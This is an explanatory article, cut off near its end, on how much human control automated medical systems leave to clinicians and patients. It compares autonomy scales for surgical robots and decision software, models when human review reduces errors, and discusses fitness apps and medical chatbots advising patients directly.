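# Human control in automated medical decisions, from fitness advice to autonomous surgery

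## What does it mean for a human to control a medical decision?

Automated medical decision-making uses software and machines to do part of the work of diagnosing and treating people. Examples range from a fitness app that proposes a run, to a hospital program that warns of a dangerous infection, to a pump that adjusts a drug by itself, to a robot that mills bone to fit an implant. These systems vary widely in how much control they leave to the doctor or patient. Some only advise, some act on the body while a person watches, some act first and leave a record for someone to check, and a few act with nobody checking.

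A human can control a medical decision in different ways. One surgeon may guide every movement of an instrument by hand, while another approves a plan and then stands by as a robot carries it out. Both control the operation, but they have different chances of catching a mistake. The terms "manual" and "automated" are too coarse to describe this difference.

### The parts of a decision

A clinical decision, such as whether to operate, involves gathering information about the patient, generating options, selecting one, carrying it out, and monitoring the result, which may start the cycle again. A machine can take over any one of these jobs while people keep the rest.

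*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is the classic version of this idea in engineering psychology. They wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. The model divides these functions into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing the action. Each has its own level of automation, so a system can be highly automatic in one and manual in another.

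They use a ten-point scale for the selecting step. At level 1 the computer gives no help. Over the next three levels it offers a full set of alternatives, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the human, and by level 10 it acts and ignores the human altogether. Moving from level 5 to level 6 may take only a small change in the software, but it means that if the doctor is busy elsewhere, the treatment starts instead of waiting for approval.

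The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes safety standards for electrical equipment, made a similar split for medical devices. Its guidance document for manufacturers, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017), breaks a device's "degree of autonomy" into four functions: generate, select, execute and monitor. One of the document's classification methods is binary, assigning each function to either the human or the machine. This allows 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, more than a six-grade scale can distinguish, and shared functions would add others.

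Neither list quite covers the five jobs. The IEC functions have no separate entry for gathering information, so it has to come under monitoring, and Parasuraman and his co-authors have no separate entry for checking the result. With all five in view, three ordinary examples look like this:

| | App that suggests a run | Hospital alert for sepsis | Robot that mills bone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Watch records heart rate and sleep | Software reads vital signs and laboratory results | Scanner images the bone; surgeon matches the images to the patient on the table |
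| Generate options | App | Clinician | Surgeon, often with planning software |
| Select one | App picks; user accepts or ignores | Clinician | Surgeon |
| Carry it out | User | Clinical team | Robot |
| Monitor the result | User and watch | Clinicians and software | Surgeon, with the robot's sensors |

The app makes most of the choices but carries out none of them, and the robot does nearly the reverse. Which one is "more automated" therefore depends on which row of the table we compare.

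The middle column is about sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. A typical alert flags a patient and leaves the clinician to work out what to do, so it covers little more than the first row plus some analysis. Other sepsis software can take on much more of the decision. In *Levels of Autonomy & Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) describe their AI Clinician, which recommends how to treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). It learned by reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the strategy with the best long-run outcome. Most diagnostic software instead learns to reproduce labels that people have supplied.

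This also makes the human's part harder. Festor and colleagues point out that no gold standard exists for treating sepsis, and clinicians pursue aims that can conflict. For example, a large volume of fluid may help the heart now but harm the kidneys days later. A doctor can check a scan reading against the scan, but has no known correct answer to check a recommended dose against.

### Where the human stands

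The second half of the vocabulary concerns when, if ever, a person checks the machine's work. There are four basic arrangements.

- *Approval before action*: a human must accept each machine output before it takes effect. Engineers often call this having a "human in the loop".
- *Supervision during action*: the machine acts while a human watches and can stop it, a "human on the loop".
- *Audit afterwards*: people check all of the machine's decisions, or a sample, once they have taken effect.
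- *No routine review*: nobody looks at individual cases unless a complaint or an accident brings one up.

Approval is the usual arrangement in hospitals, and it comes in two forms. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes a sequential workflow, in which the clinician reviews the case before seeing the machine's output, from a concurrent one, in which the output is visible from the start. The clinician makes the final decision in both, but only the sequential workflow lets the clinician form an opinion before the machine's output can influence it.

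A human *overrides* a system by rejecting or changing its output, whether or not the human is right. In *escalation*, the system passes a case to a human because its confidence is low or the case falls outside set limits. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a legal analysis of European data protection law, has a middle category for systems that escalate. It calls them "partially automated" because they make the medical decision themselves but ask for human input in certain cases. Patients in such a system get different amounts of human attention depending on the software's level of confidence in their case.

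With the bone-milling robot, the surgeon has two of the four roles, approving the plan before the cut and supervising during it. Reviewing the plan lets the surgeon catch a badly placed implant. Supervising the cut gives the surgeon a chance to catch an error the plan can't show, such as a bone that has shifted since the surgeon lined it up with the images.

With the running app, whether a human is in control depends on which human is meant. No clinician reviews the app's suggestions, but the user chooses whether to follow each one. Someone could truthfully say the app has a human in the loop, even though a user with a heart condition may not know that a hard run is a bad idea for them.

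A person can formally approve a medical action without being able to judge whether it is needed, as with the automated external defibrillators found in railway stations. The device analyses the heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed. Semi-automatic models then wait for a bystander to press a button, while fully automatic ones deliver the shock after a warning. Pressing the button formally counts as approval before action, but the bystander can't read a heart rhythm and can usefully judge only whether anyone is touching the patient.

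The sepsis alert has a different gap. A clinician decides what to do about every alert that fires, but nobody approves the absence of an alert. If staff come to rely on the alert to find sick patients, the software's failure to flag someone takes effect without a human ever having considered it.

A system is *assistive* if its output only informs a human who makes the decision, and *autonomous* if its output takes effect without a human approving the individual case. A system that acts without this approval is autonomous even if a human supervises it constantly or a doctor has thirty seconds to object. Many authors use "autonomous" more loosely. The IEC reserves the word for full autonomy, but notes that people commonly apply it to any system with a "high" degree of autonomy, without specifying what counts as high. It recommends using the word with care.

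### The scales

Several groups have tried to reduce all this to a single grade. *Medical robotics*, an editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), contains the best-known scale for surgical robots. It offers six levels as "one possible framework", prompted by the existing levels for self-driving cars.

- Level 0, no autonomy. The machine follows the user's commands. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation here, in which a robot reproduces the movements of a surgeon at a console, even if the robot scales those movements down.
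- Level 1, robot assistance. The human keeps continuous control, and the robot adds mechanical guidance, such as a boundary the instrument can't cross.
- Level 2, task autonomy. The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it. The surgeon indicates where a row of stitches should go, for instance, then monitors and intervenes if necessary.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy. The system generates strategies, and the human selects one or approves the system's own selection.
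- Level 4, high autonomy. The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision, like a surgical trainee with a senior surgeon in the room.
- Level 5, full autonomy. The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed. In 2017 the editorial called this science fiction.

The surgeon hands over more at each step up this scale, starting with a constraint on movement, then a task, then a plan, and finally medical judgment. The important break is between Levels 1 and 2, where control changes from continuous to discrete and the surgeon, instead of steering, gives an order and watches.

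Festor and colleagues built their scale for decision support, where the machine may never touch the patient. Its five levels, from 0 (no AI) to 4, describe how human and machine interact to reach a decision and who is responsible for it. At level 1, clinicians can consult the AI's recommendations or ignore them, and the team could work without them. At level 2, the AI changes drug doses while doctors continually check. At level 3, continuous checking stops, and the AI has to detect when it is uncertain and alert a human. At level 4, there is no human backup. In their table, responsibility passes from the human to the AI between levels 2 and 3. They give a ventilator that weans patients off breathing support as a typical level 3 device, and they doubt whether level 4 would ever be desirable in healthcare.

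Danielle Bitterman and colleagues proposed a graded model for medical AI in 2020. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists its five degrees: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. The group's own summary, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, presents it as a risk-based model to inform regulation and clinical evaluation. The grade depends on who monitors the patient and responds to events, who is available as a backup decision-maker, and how narrow a domain and population the system serves. The last criterion distinguishes the model from the scale of Festor and colleagues. A flawless system confined to one kind of drug could reach Festor's level 4, which only requires competence within a defined scope, but not Bitterman's top level, which requires a system to work in any medical setting.

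The American Medical Association (AMA) classified software for a more practical reason, billing. American doctors report their services with a code set called Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), and the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts AI services by their output. *Assistive* software supplies clinically relevant data without deriving a score or classification. *Augmentative* software derives one but draws no conclusion. *Autonomous* software interprets the data independently and recommends or starts an action. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, the physician gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts treatment automatically and continues unless a physician intervenes.

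An earlier version, AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), included example products, classifying an algorithm that assesses the risk of heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram as assistive, an estimate of blood flow in the coronary arteries as augmentative, and automated retinal imaging as autonomous. According to AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, applicants and reviewers needed more clarity about the boundaries between categories, especially between assistive and augmentative. This matters because the code set has grown from one AI code in 2021 to 43.

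*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a three-level scale for medical agents, which are programs that plan a series of steps, call on other software and act on the results. An assisted agent answers queries or drafts reports, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent breaks a task into parts and runs the tools it needs, and a clinician reviews the result before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to scheduling the follow-up, and escalates exceptions to a human. A clinician must approve the agent's work before action at both of the first two levels, but a cooperative agent does more before the clinician sees anything, so there is more to check. The scale has no level between approval and escalation for a human who watches continuously.

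### Same machine, different grade

Because the scales measure different things, they often give the same product different grades. One example is a closed-loop system that adjusts an anaesthetic during surgery while an anaesthetist watches. Festor and colleagues put it at level 2 of 4, with the human responsible, because the anaesthetist is present. Under the AMA's 2026 wording, it would seem to fit autonomous Level III, the highest class, because the software starts and continues treatment by itself.

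The AMA's Level I causes the opposite confusion. The AMA calls Level I software "autonomous" although nothing happens until a physician agrees, so it is assistive by the definitions given earlier. The AMA also classes automated retinal screening as autonomous, yet Zhu and colleagues write that no current system fully achieves their top level. That level requires a system to automate the entire workflow, while a retinal screener automates one decision within it.

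David Lyell's classification, which appears in Macquarie University's *AI will enhance healthcare, but caution is needed*, distinguishes devices that duplicate the clinician's work from devices that contribute something separate. Software that marks possible cancers on a mammogram is in the first group if the clinician also reads the mammogram. Lyell calls the second group "autonomous information" and gives the example of an electrocardiogram device that interprets heart rhythm. The clinician still makes the diagnosis, but may have no independent reading to compare with the device's.

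Dental implant robots receive different level numbers on different autonomy scales. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery* uses the scale of Yang and colleagues and assigns Level 1 to robots that guide a handpiece the dentist holds, and Level 2 to robots that drill to a plan under supervision. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places implant robots at Level 3. The number is higher because the dental framework also covers software that only informs, which occupies the lower levels, so Level 3 is the first at which a system may act.

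More worryingly, people disagree even when they use nominally the same surgical scale. Yang and colleagues put teleoperation at Level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* puts it at Level 1. *Surgery 4.0* also grades bone milling as Level 4, because the robot removes the bone "under supervision but not by hand". *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI* places pre-programmed bone drilling at Level 2, because the surgeon supplies all the parameters and the robot can't plan or adapt. In terms of the table of five jobs, the Level 4 grade depends on who carries out the cut, and the Level 2 grade depends on who generates and selects the plan. The 2017 editorial supports the Level 2 grade, since it defines that level as a discrete task that a human starts. If planning software proposed the cut and the surgeon only approved it, the same robot could reasonably be graded Level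 3.

Even that claim depends on which definition of Level 3 is used. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, a review of machines that the US Food and Drug Administration has allowed onto the market, defines a Level 3 robot as one that offers strategies for the surgeon to choose from or revise. A Level 4 robot selects the best plan itself, waits for approval, and must then be able to finish without help. Yang and colleagues had put approval of a machine-selected strategy at Level 3.

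The loosest use of the levels comes from a laboratory test of a robot that steers a colonoscope through a training model of the bowel. *In vitro development of the Autonomous Colonoscope Robot System (ACRS)* counted a run as Level 4 if the robot completed it alone and as Level 3 if a person had to help it past a difficult spot. The paper states that this departs from the original definition. A level in this sense describes how a particular run went, so the same robot could have different levels on different runs.

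Some researchers have responded by rating more than autonomy. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, rate the difficulty of the task and of the surroundings separately from autonomy, so moving pegs on a plastic training board no longer gets the same description as stitching living tissue. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves, overrides and remains accountable. For a typical bone-milling robot, the entry might read: "The robot cuts along a fixed path. Planning software suggests the implant position. The surgeon does not guide the cut by hand. The surgeon sets the goal, approves the plan, can stop the cut and is accountable for it." A surgeon could check every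 part of this entry, though it is longer than "Level 2" or "Level 4".

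## When does human review lower the risk of harm?

A surgeon who reviews a robot's plan may catch a mistake in it, but may also change a plan that was correct. Anyone who reviews a machine's output can do either, so adding a reviewer does not necessarily lower the risk of harm. The effect depends on how good the reviewer is and how often the machine is wrong.

### A small model of review

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose every output of a machine is either right or wrong, and a human checks each one before it takes effect. Let

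- *e* be the machine's error rate,
- *d* be the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong output,
- *o* be the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one.

Without review, the error rate is *e*. With review, the remaining errors are the machine errors that the reviewer missed, plus the new errors that the reviewer introduced:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

Review helps only if this is smaller than *e*, which rearranges to

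*e* > *o* / (*d* + *o*)

Take a reviewer who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and spoils 2% of right ones. Here is what happens over 10,000 cases with a mediocre machine and a good one:

| | Machine wrong 5% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 300 | 60 |
| Right outputs the reviewer spoils | 190 | 198 |
| Errors with review | 390 (3.9%) | 238 (about 2.4%) |

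The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, but the better machine makes fewer errors to correct and produces about as many right outputs that the reviewer could wrongly change. With this reviewer, review adds more errors than it removes when the machine's error rate is below 0.02/0.62, or about 3.2%.

The same condition can be written as *d*/*o* > (1 − *e*)/*e*. This reviewer is 30 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. A machine with a 5% error rate is right 19 times for every error, so a ratio of 30 meets the condition. At a 1% error rate, the machine is right 99 times for every error, and a ratio of 30 is too low. If the machine were perfect, this reviewer would introduce errors in 2% of cases.

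Spoiling fewer right outputs lowers the threshold more here than catching more wrong ones. Halving *o* to 1% lowers it to about 1.6%, while raising *d* from 60% to 90% lowers it only to about 2.2%.

Real reviewers can't set the two rates independently. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the reviewer's job as signal detection, which means telling a real signal from noise. A reviewer has some degree of suspicion about each output and intervenes when it passes a cut-off. With a lower cut-off, the reviewer catches more errors but also spoils more correct outputs. If a hospital told the reviewer above to be more sceptical, *d* might rise to 80% and *o* to 6%. With the 5% machine, the error rate after review would then be 6.7%, higher than the 5% without review.

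Better information or training can improve *d* without this drawback. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also uses signal detection, separates monitoring from intervention, because the reviewer has to notice a problem and then be able to act on it. In the model, *d* combines the two, so a reviewer who notices 75% of errors and fixes 80% of those corrects 60% overall.

The rates may also change as the machine improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors are very costly, cites evidence that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. So *d* may fall as *e* falls. If *d* fell from 60% to 40% with *o* unchanged, the threshold would rise from 3.2% to 4.8%, and review would no longer lower the risk of harm for a machine whose error rate had just fallen to 4%.

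Motivation could have a similar effect. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) analyses workers who label data with an AI assistant and can submit its output unchanged. If their pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as the assistant approaches perfection, because effort so rarely changes the result. Hospitals don't pay doctors this way, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly, but a doctor who has agreed with the last 500 outputs also has little reason to examine the next one closely. The paper's model leaves out spoiled outputs, which is equivalent to setting *o* to zero. Under that assumption, review can never raise the error rate, and the only question is whether it is worth the money.

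Researchers therefore need to measure *d* and *o* for each particular task, as they have done for several kinds of clinical software. The European Union's data protection supervisor warns that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025).

### What the model leaves out

The model treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose software that reads scans for cancer mostly errs by missing tumours, and the reviewer mostly errs by sending healthy people for a second scan. With the 1% machine, the reviewer corrects 60 errors and creates 198 new ones. Review still reduces total harm if a missed tumour is more than 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which it surely is. If the reviewer instead tends to dismiss real tumours that the software found, weighting errors by severity makes review look even worse than the raw count does.

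In *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues advise hospitals to vet the types of errors an AI system makes as well as the rate, because these systems can be wrong with high confidence and in less regular or predictable ways than people.

Review also delays care for every patient, including those for whom the machine was right. With the 5% machine, review removes 110 errors per 10,000 cases. If waiting for the reviewer harms more than 110 of those 10,000 patients to a similar degree, review does more harm than good. Waiting an hour probably harms nobody for a routine scan, but it might in an emergency. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter for professionals in medical regulation, gives the example of a robot for eye surgery, where a human may be too slow and see too little to control the action in real time. It may be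 safer there to let the robot operate without real-time human control and review its performance afterwards, for individual patients or groups.

Even where delay is harmless, review takes up the reviewer's time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) weighs checking time against missed errors for an AI model that checks company accounts. Each look at a line takes 3 minutes, a full check takes 27, and a missed error wastes 10 hours. A full check therefore saves time only if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. This threshold doesn't depend on spoiled outputs, so it would apply even to a reviewer who never made a mistake. A clinic would have to add it to the threshold from the review model.

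Human review helps less when the human and the machine make the same errors. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) considers a human who spots 80% of hazards working alongside an AI that spots 70%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so together they catch 94%. But if the AI also misses every hazard that the human misses, the pair catches 80%, the same as the human alone. Both could easily miss a faint tumour on a blurred scan, for example. In the review model, *d* therefore has to be estimated from the machine's actual errors, because a reviewer who does well on an ordinary set of hard cases may do badly on the cases the machine gets wrong.

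Finally, the model treats each case as a separate event, but a software fault repeats across cases. A surgeon with a bad habit harms some of their own patients, while a bad line of code can harm patients in every hospital that has installed it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, drew attention to this problem in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014). Copies of medical software spread widely, often outside the manufacturer's control, and manufacturers often leave it to users to install updates. Some hospitals may therefore keep running a faulty version after a corrected one exists.

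When software makes the same kind of decision for many patients, auditing cases together can work better than approving them one at a time. If the software is wrong for 1% of patients, all of whom have pacemakers, a doctor who approves each case separately may fix an occasional odd result without suspecting a pattern. Someone who audits a thousand cases together is more likely to notice what the failures have in common, though only after those patients have received the wrong output. The audit can then lead to a single repair that protects later patients.

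A higher volume of decisions can also increase total harm, even when no fault is repeated. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of a review agency that halves its errors per application while AI triples the number of applications, so harmful approvals rise by half.

### Autonomy and severity are different things

How much a machine decides by itself does not determine how much damage a mistake would do. A running app can choose a workout by itself, but a bad choice will usually leave a healthy user with sore legs, and the user can stop halfway. A teleoperated surgical robot has no autonomy on the scale usually used to rate surgical robots, but if the surgeon steers its blade to the wrong place, it may cut open an artery, and nobody can undo the cut.

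Among real products, too, more autonomy does not always mean more risk. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* ranks a machine that plans and performs the extraction of hair follicles for transplants among the most autonomous, above robots that surgeons steer during major abdominal operations. The review cautions that levels of autonomy do not fully classify risk, because risk depends on the procedure. Festor and colleagues accept that autonomy and risk tend to rise together, but note that the setting determines the absolute risk, so a machine that mows a lawn badly is a smaller problem than one that fails to keep a car in its lane on a motorway.

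IMDRF's 2014 matrix is the best-known attempt to grade the risk of medical software. It sorts software into four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest), based on how the software's output is used and how serious the patient's condition is.

| Use of the output | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs management | I | I | II |
| Drives management | I | II | III |
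| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Someone or something will act immediately or soon on output that "treats or diagnoses". Output that "drives" management helps guide the next test or treatment, and output that "informs" management does not trigger any near-term action. Software for the same disease can therefore fall into more than one category. Software that diagnoses a skin lesion as malignant or benign is in Category IV. Software that photographs the lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement the other information a doctor uses, is in Category III.

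The rows do not show who must approve the output, although they look a little like a scale of autonomy. A diagnosis can have the same category whether or not a doctor confirms it. The columns reflect parts of the human's role. IMDRF describes a serious condition as one where treatment is normally not urgent, which gives the user a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. Under its rule for lay users, a serious condition counts as critical if they use the software without professional support. For example, IMDRF lists an insulin-dose calculator for people with diabetes in Category II because it aids treatment of a serious condition. If patients used it without professional support, the lay-user rule would seem to move it to Category III, with no change to the software.

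The matrix excludes software with no medical purpose, such as many fitness apps, and software that drives hardware such as robots and pumps, so it covers neither the running app nor the surgical robot. A later document, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), also covers software inside devices. It lists degree of autonomy as a feature separate from the state of the disease, with four values: autonomous, conditionally autonomous, supervised and non-autonomous. It offers no new matrix to combine these features, on the grounds that regulators in different countries may reasonably reach different answers.

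### Matching review to risk

If some machine errors matter far more than others, it seems sensible to spend reviewers' time where the danger is greatest. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses a matrix to combine ratings of the AI's influence on a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision into a level of risk. The rating of consequences depends on how severe and how probable the harm would be, and whether anyone could detect the error in time. At the highest level of risk, a human makes the decision and the AI only supports it. At medium to medium-high risk, a human must approve each output before action. At low to medium risk, the AI acts while a human supervises.

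Kandikatla and Radeljić argue that reviewing everything in the same way would be slow and burdensome, and reviewers who must approve thousands of trivial outputs have less attention left for the dangerous ones. In the review model, selective review can also reduce errors. For the machine with a 1% error rate, reviewing all 10,000 cases raised the number of errors from 100 to 238. Suppose the machine can identify 1,000 cases as uncertain, and that these contain 60 of its 100 errors. If it escalates only those cases, the reviewer corrects 36 errors and spoils about 19 right outputs, so the total falls to about 83. Review now helps because the error rate among the cases the reviewer sees is 6%, compared with 1% overall.

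This only works if the machine can detect when it is likely to be wrong, and it would not escalate the confident errors that Hashimoto and colleagues describe. A less obvious version of the problem appears in the main worked example of IMDRF's 2025 document, which is software that searches health records for people with prediabetes, the stage before diabetes. Clinicians review everyone above a risk threshold but never learn about the people below it, so *d* is zero for a patient whom the software wrongly leaves out. IMDRF considers the overall risk fairly low because the condition is not urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. There is much less time to find a missed case of sepsis.

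Matching review to severity does not ensure that it reduces harm, because a reviewer who makes things worse will still do so when the stakes are high. If every error in one task is ten times as harmful as in another, that applies both to the errors the reviewer corrects and to those the reviewer introduces, so the factor of ten cancels out and the threshold stays at 3.2%. High stakes are, however, a good reason to pay for a better reviewer, with more time and more information.

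The main difficulty, though, is that someone has to know the risk before matching the level of review to it. Kandikatla and Radeljić classify automated appointment scheduling as low to medium risk because a mistake is unlikely to harm anyone's health directly. That is plausible for a routine check-up but much less so for an urgent cancer referral. The probability of failure is even harder to judge than the severity of harm. According to IMDRF, there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating risk from the other factors, such as how bad the resulting harm would be. This is a reasonable way to rank devices by how much scrutiny they need, but it can't show whether review helps, because almost any reviewer would improve on software that is assumed to always fail.

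*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never find out, even with experience, whether it is better than they are, partly because they can't check every decision against the truth. A doctor who overrides a recommendation to operate, for example, may never learn whether the patient needed the operation. Checking decisions is even harder in sepsis treatment, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare a dose with.

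### What a run without failures proves

Often the only evidence about a new system is that nothing has gone wrong so far. Statistics can say how much this is worth. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were above this bound, a clean run of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

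| Cases without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Shortcut, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Statisticians call the shortcut the "rule of three". In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons during the boom in keyhole surgery, when some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. The same arithmetic applies to an AI that prescribes drugs or a robot that operates.

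A run of correct outputs long enough to justify removing a clumsy reviewer can be far too short to rule out a rare catastrophe. With the invented reviewer from earlier, 92 correct outputs in a row would put the bound below the 3.2% threshold, which would be some evidence for dropping that reviewer. Showing that a machine kills fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a death.

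The bound is a worst case, and some statisticians find it too pessimistic for comparing treatments. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, propose 2/(5*n*) as a single best estimate instead. In one of their examples, a hospital had about two serious incidents in 500 insertions of feeding tubes, a rate of 0.4%. It then required a senior radiologist to confirm each tube's position on an X-ray before use, and the next 125 insertions went without a known complication. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.4%, six times the old rate. The formula from Quigley and colleagues gives 0.32%, which they take to suggest an improvement. That inference seems too strong, because if the check had made no difference and the rate were still 0.4%, there would be about a 61% chance of seeing no complications in 125 insertions.

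Both formulas also assume that someone would notice a failure, that the cases are independent, and that future patients resemble past ones. All of these assumptions can fail for medical software. A thousand good results provide very little evidence about pacemaker patients if none of those results came from a patient with a pacemaker. An update may introduce a new fault, so cases from the old version may not be evidence that the new one is safe.

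A long period without failures can also weaken human review. RAPS describes a car that needs a driver ready to take over but might go 100,000 kilometres before its first accident. By then, the driver may trust the car too much to react. The same could happen to a doctor who supervises a reliable machine. The doctor's ability to step in also needs testing, because the machine's record doesn't measure it.

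## What happens when advice goes straight to the patient, from fitness apps to chatbots?

A doctor who reviews a machine's output can catch at least some of its mistakes. When software advises patients directly, they are the only reviewers, and many can't tell good advice from bad. As a result, they may follow wrong suggestions and ignore right ones.

### From a pulse to a training plan

A fitness watch measures only a few things directly. An optical sensor shines light into the skin and records how much comes back, which changes with each pulse of blood. A motion sensor records movement. Software uses the timing of the pulses to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability, the small differences in time between beats. These differences often shrink after hard training, illness or poor sleep. The software infers sleep mainly from stillness and heart rate, whereas a sleep laboratory also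 records brain activity.

The software then compares last night's values with the user's average over recent weeks, combines the differences into a "recovery" or "readiness" score, and uses the score to make a suggestion. It might suggest a hard run if the score is high or a rest day if it is low.

Each step can go wrong. A loose strap distorts the pulse signal, and someone who lies awake without moving may be recorded as asleep. If the user has been ill for a month, the average reflects the illness. A low score can come from training, alcohol, an infection or a new drug, and the software usually can't identify the cause.

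Training targets add another error, because many apps estimate a user's maximum heart rate from age alone. The common formula, 220 minus age, gives 170 beats a minute for a 50-year-old, but a person's true maximum can differ from this by ten beats or more. A target of 85% of the estimate is about 145 beats a minute, which is 93% of the true maximum for a 50-year-old whose heart rate peaks at 155.

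For a healthy user, that usually means an unpleasant run. The same tip can be dangerous for others:

- In some kinds of heart disease, hard exercise can trigger an abnormal rhythm. Beta blockers, which many heart patients take, also hold the heart rate down, so a patient may strain towards a target that the drug puts out of reach.
- Pregnancy raises the resting heart rate and disturbs sleep, so software may score a normal change as poor recovery. A generic plan may also leave out the warning signs, such as bleeding, that should end a session.
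- For someone with an eating disorder, calorie counts and daily exercise goals can reward the behaviour that treatment is trying to stop.
- Exercise can lower blood sugar for hours. A person with diabetes who takes insulin and accepts a suggestion for an evening run, without adjusting food or insulin, may have a dangerous low during the night.

The software may have no record of any of these conditions.

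There is little evidence that such advice has hurt people. The dangers above are inferred from physiology, not from counts of injured users. Those counts would be hard to collect, since no clinician sees the advice and someone who collapses on a run may never mention the app. Many of these products also avoid the checks that US regulators require of medical devices, because their makers claim only that the products support general wellness.

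### What an alert can tell the wearer

Some wearables also warn of possible illness. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study of 13,917 Fitbit app users, provides the largest recent evidence on the signals behind such warnings. Participants described their symptoms to a chatbot, and the researchers compared its diagnoses with more than 500,000 days of wearable data. Acute infections were associated with clear changes in the body's signals, with an odds ratio above 7 for influenza. However, the researchers labelled each person with the chatbot's top diagnosis, so the result shows that the signals agree with the chatbot, not with a laboratory test.

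A reading can be strongly associated with an illness and still be a poor basis for an alert. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have influenza, 5% of the healthy users have an unusual reading on a given day, and the odds of such a reading are seven times as high for those with influenza. If every unusual reading triggered an alert, about 27 of the 100 ill users would get one, along with 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about one alert in twenty would be correct. The alert would have a *sensitivity* of 27% (the share of ill people it flags) and a *specificity* of 95% (the share of healthy people it clears).

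The other 73 ill users would get no alert, and some might take that as reassurance. As with the hospital's sepsis alert, there would be no warning for anyone to review. Breda and colleagues suggest using such signals to start a conversation with the chatbot about symptoms, which would at least let the user report what the watch can't measure.

Consumer products are already combining the two kinds of advice. In July, OpenAI began letting US users connect Apple Health data and medical records to their conversations with its ChatGPT chatbot (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

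### Good models, poor conversations

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), software trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. LLMs do very well on medical exams, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who use them make better decisions.

The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one about a student with a sudden severe headache. For each, they agreed on the right action on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or their own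 knowledge. Each participant read a scenario as if it were happening to them, then chose an action and named the conditions they had considered.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

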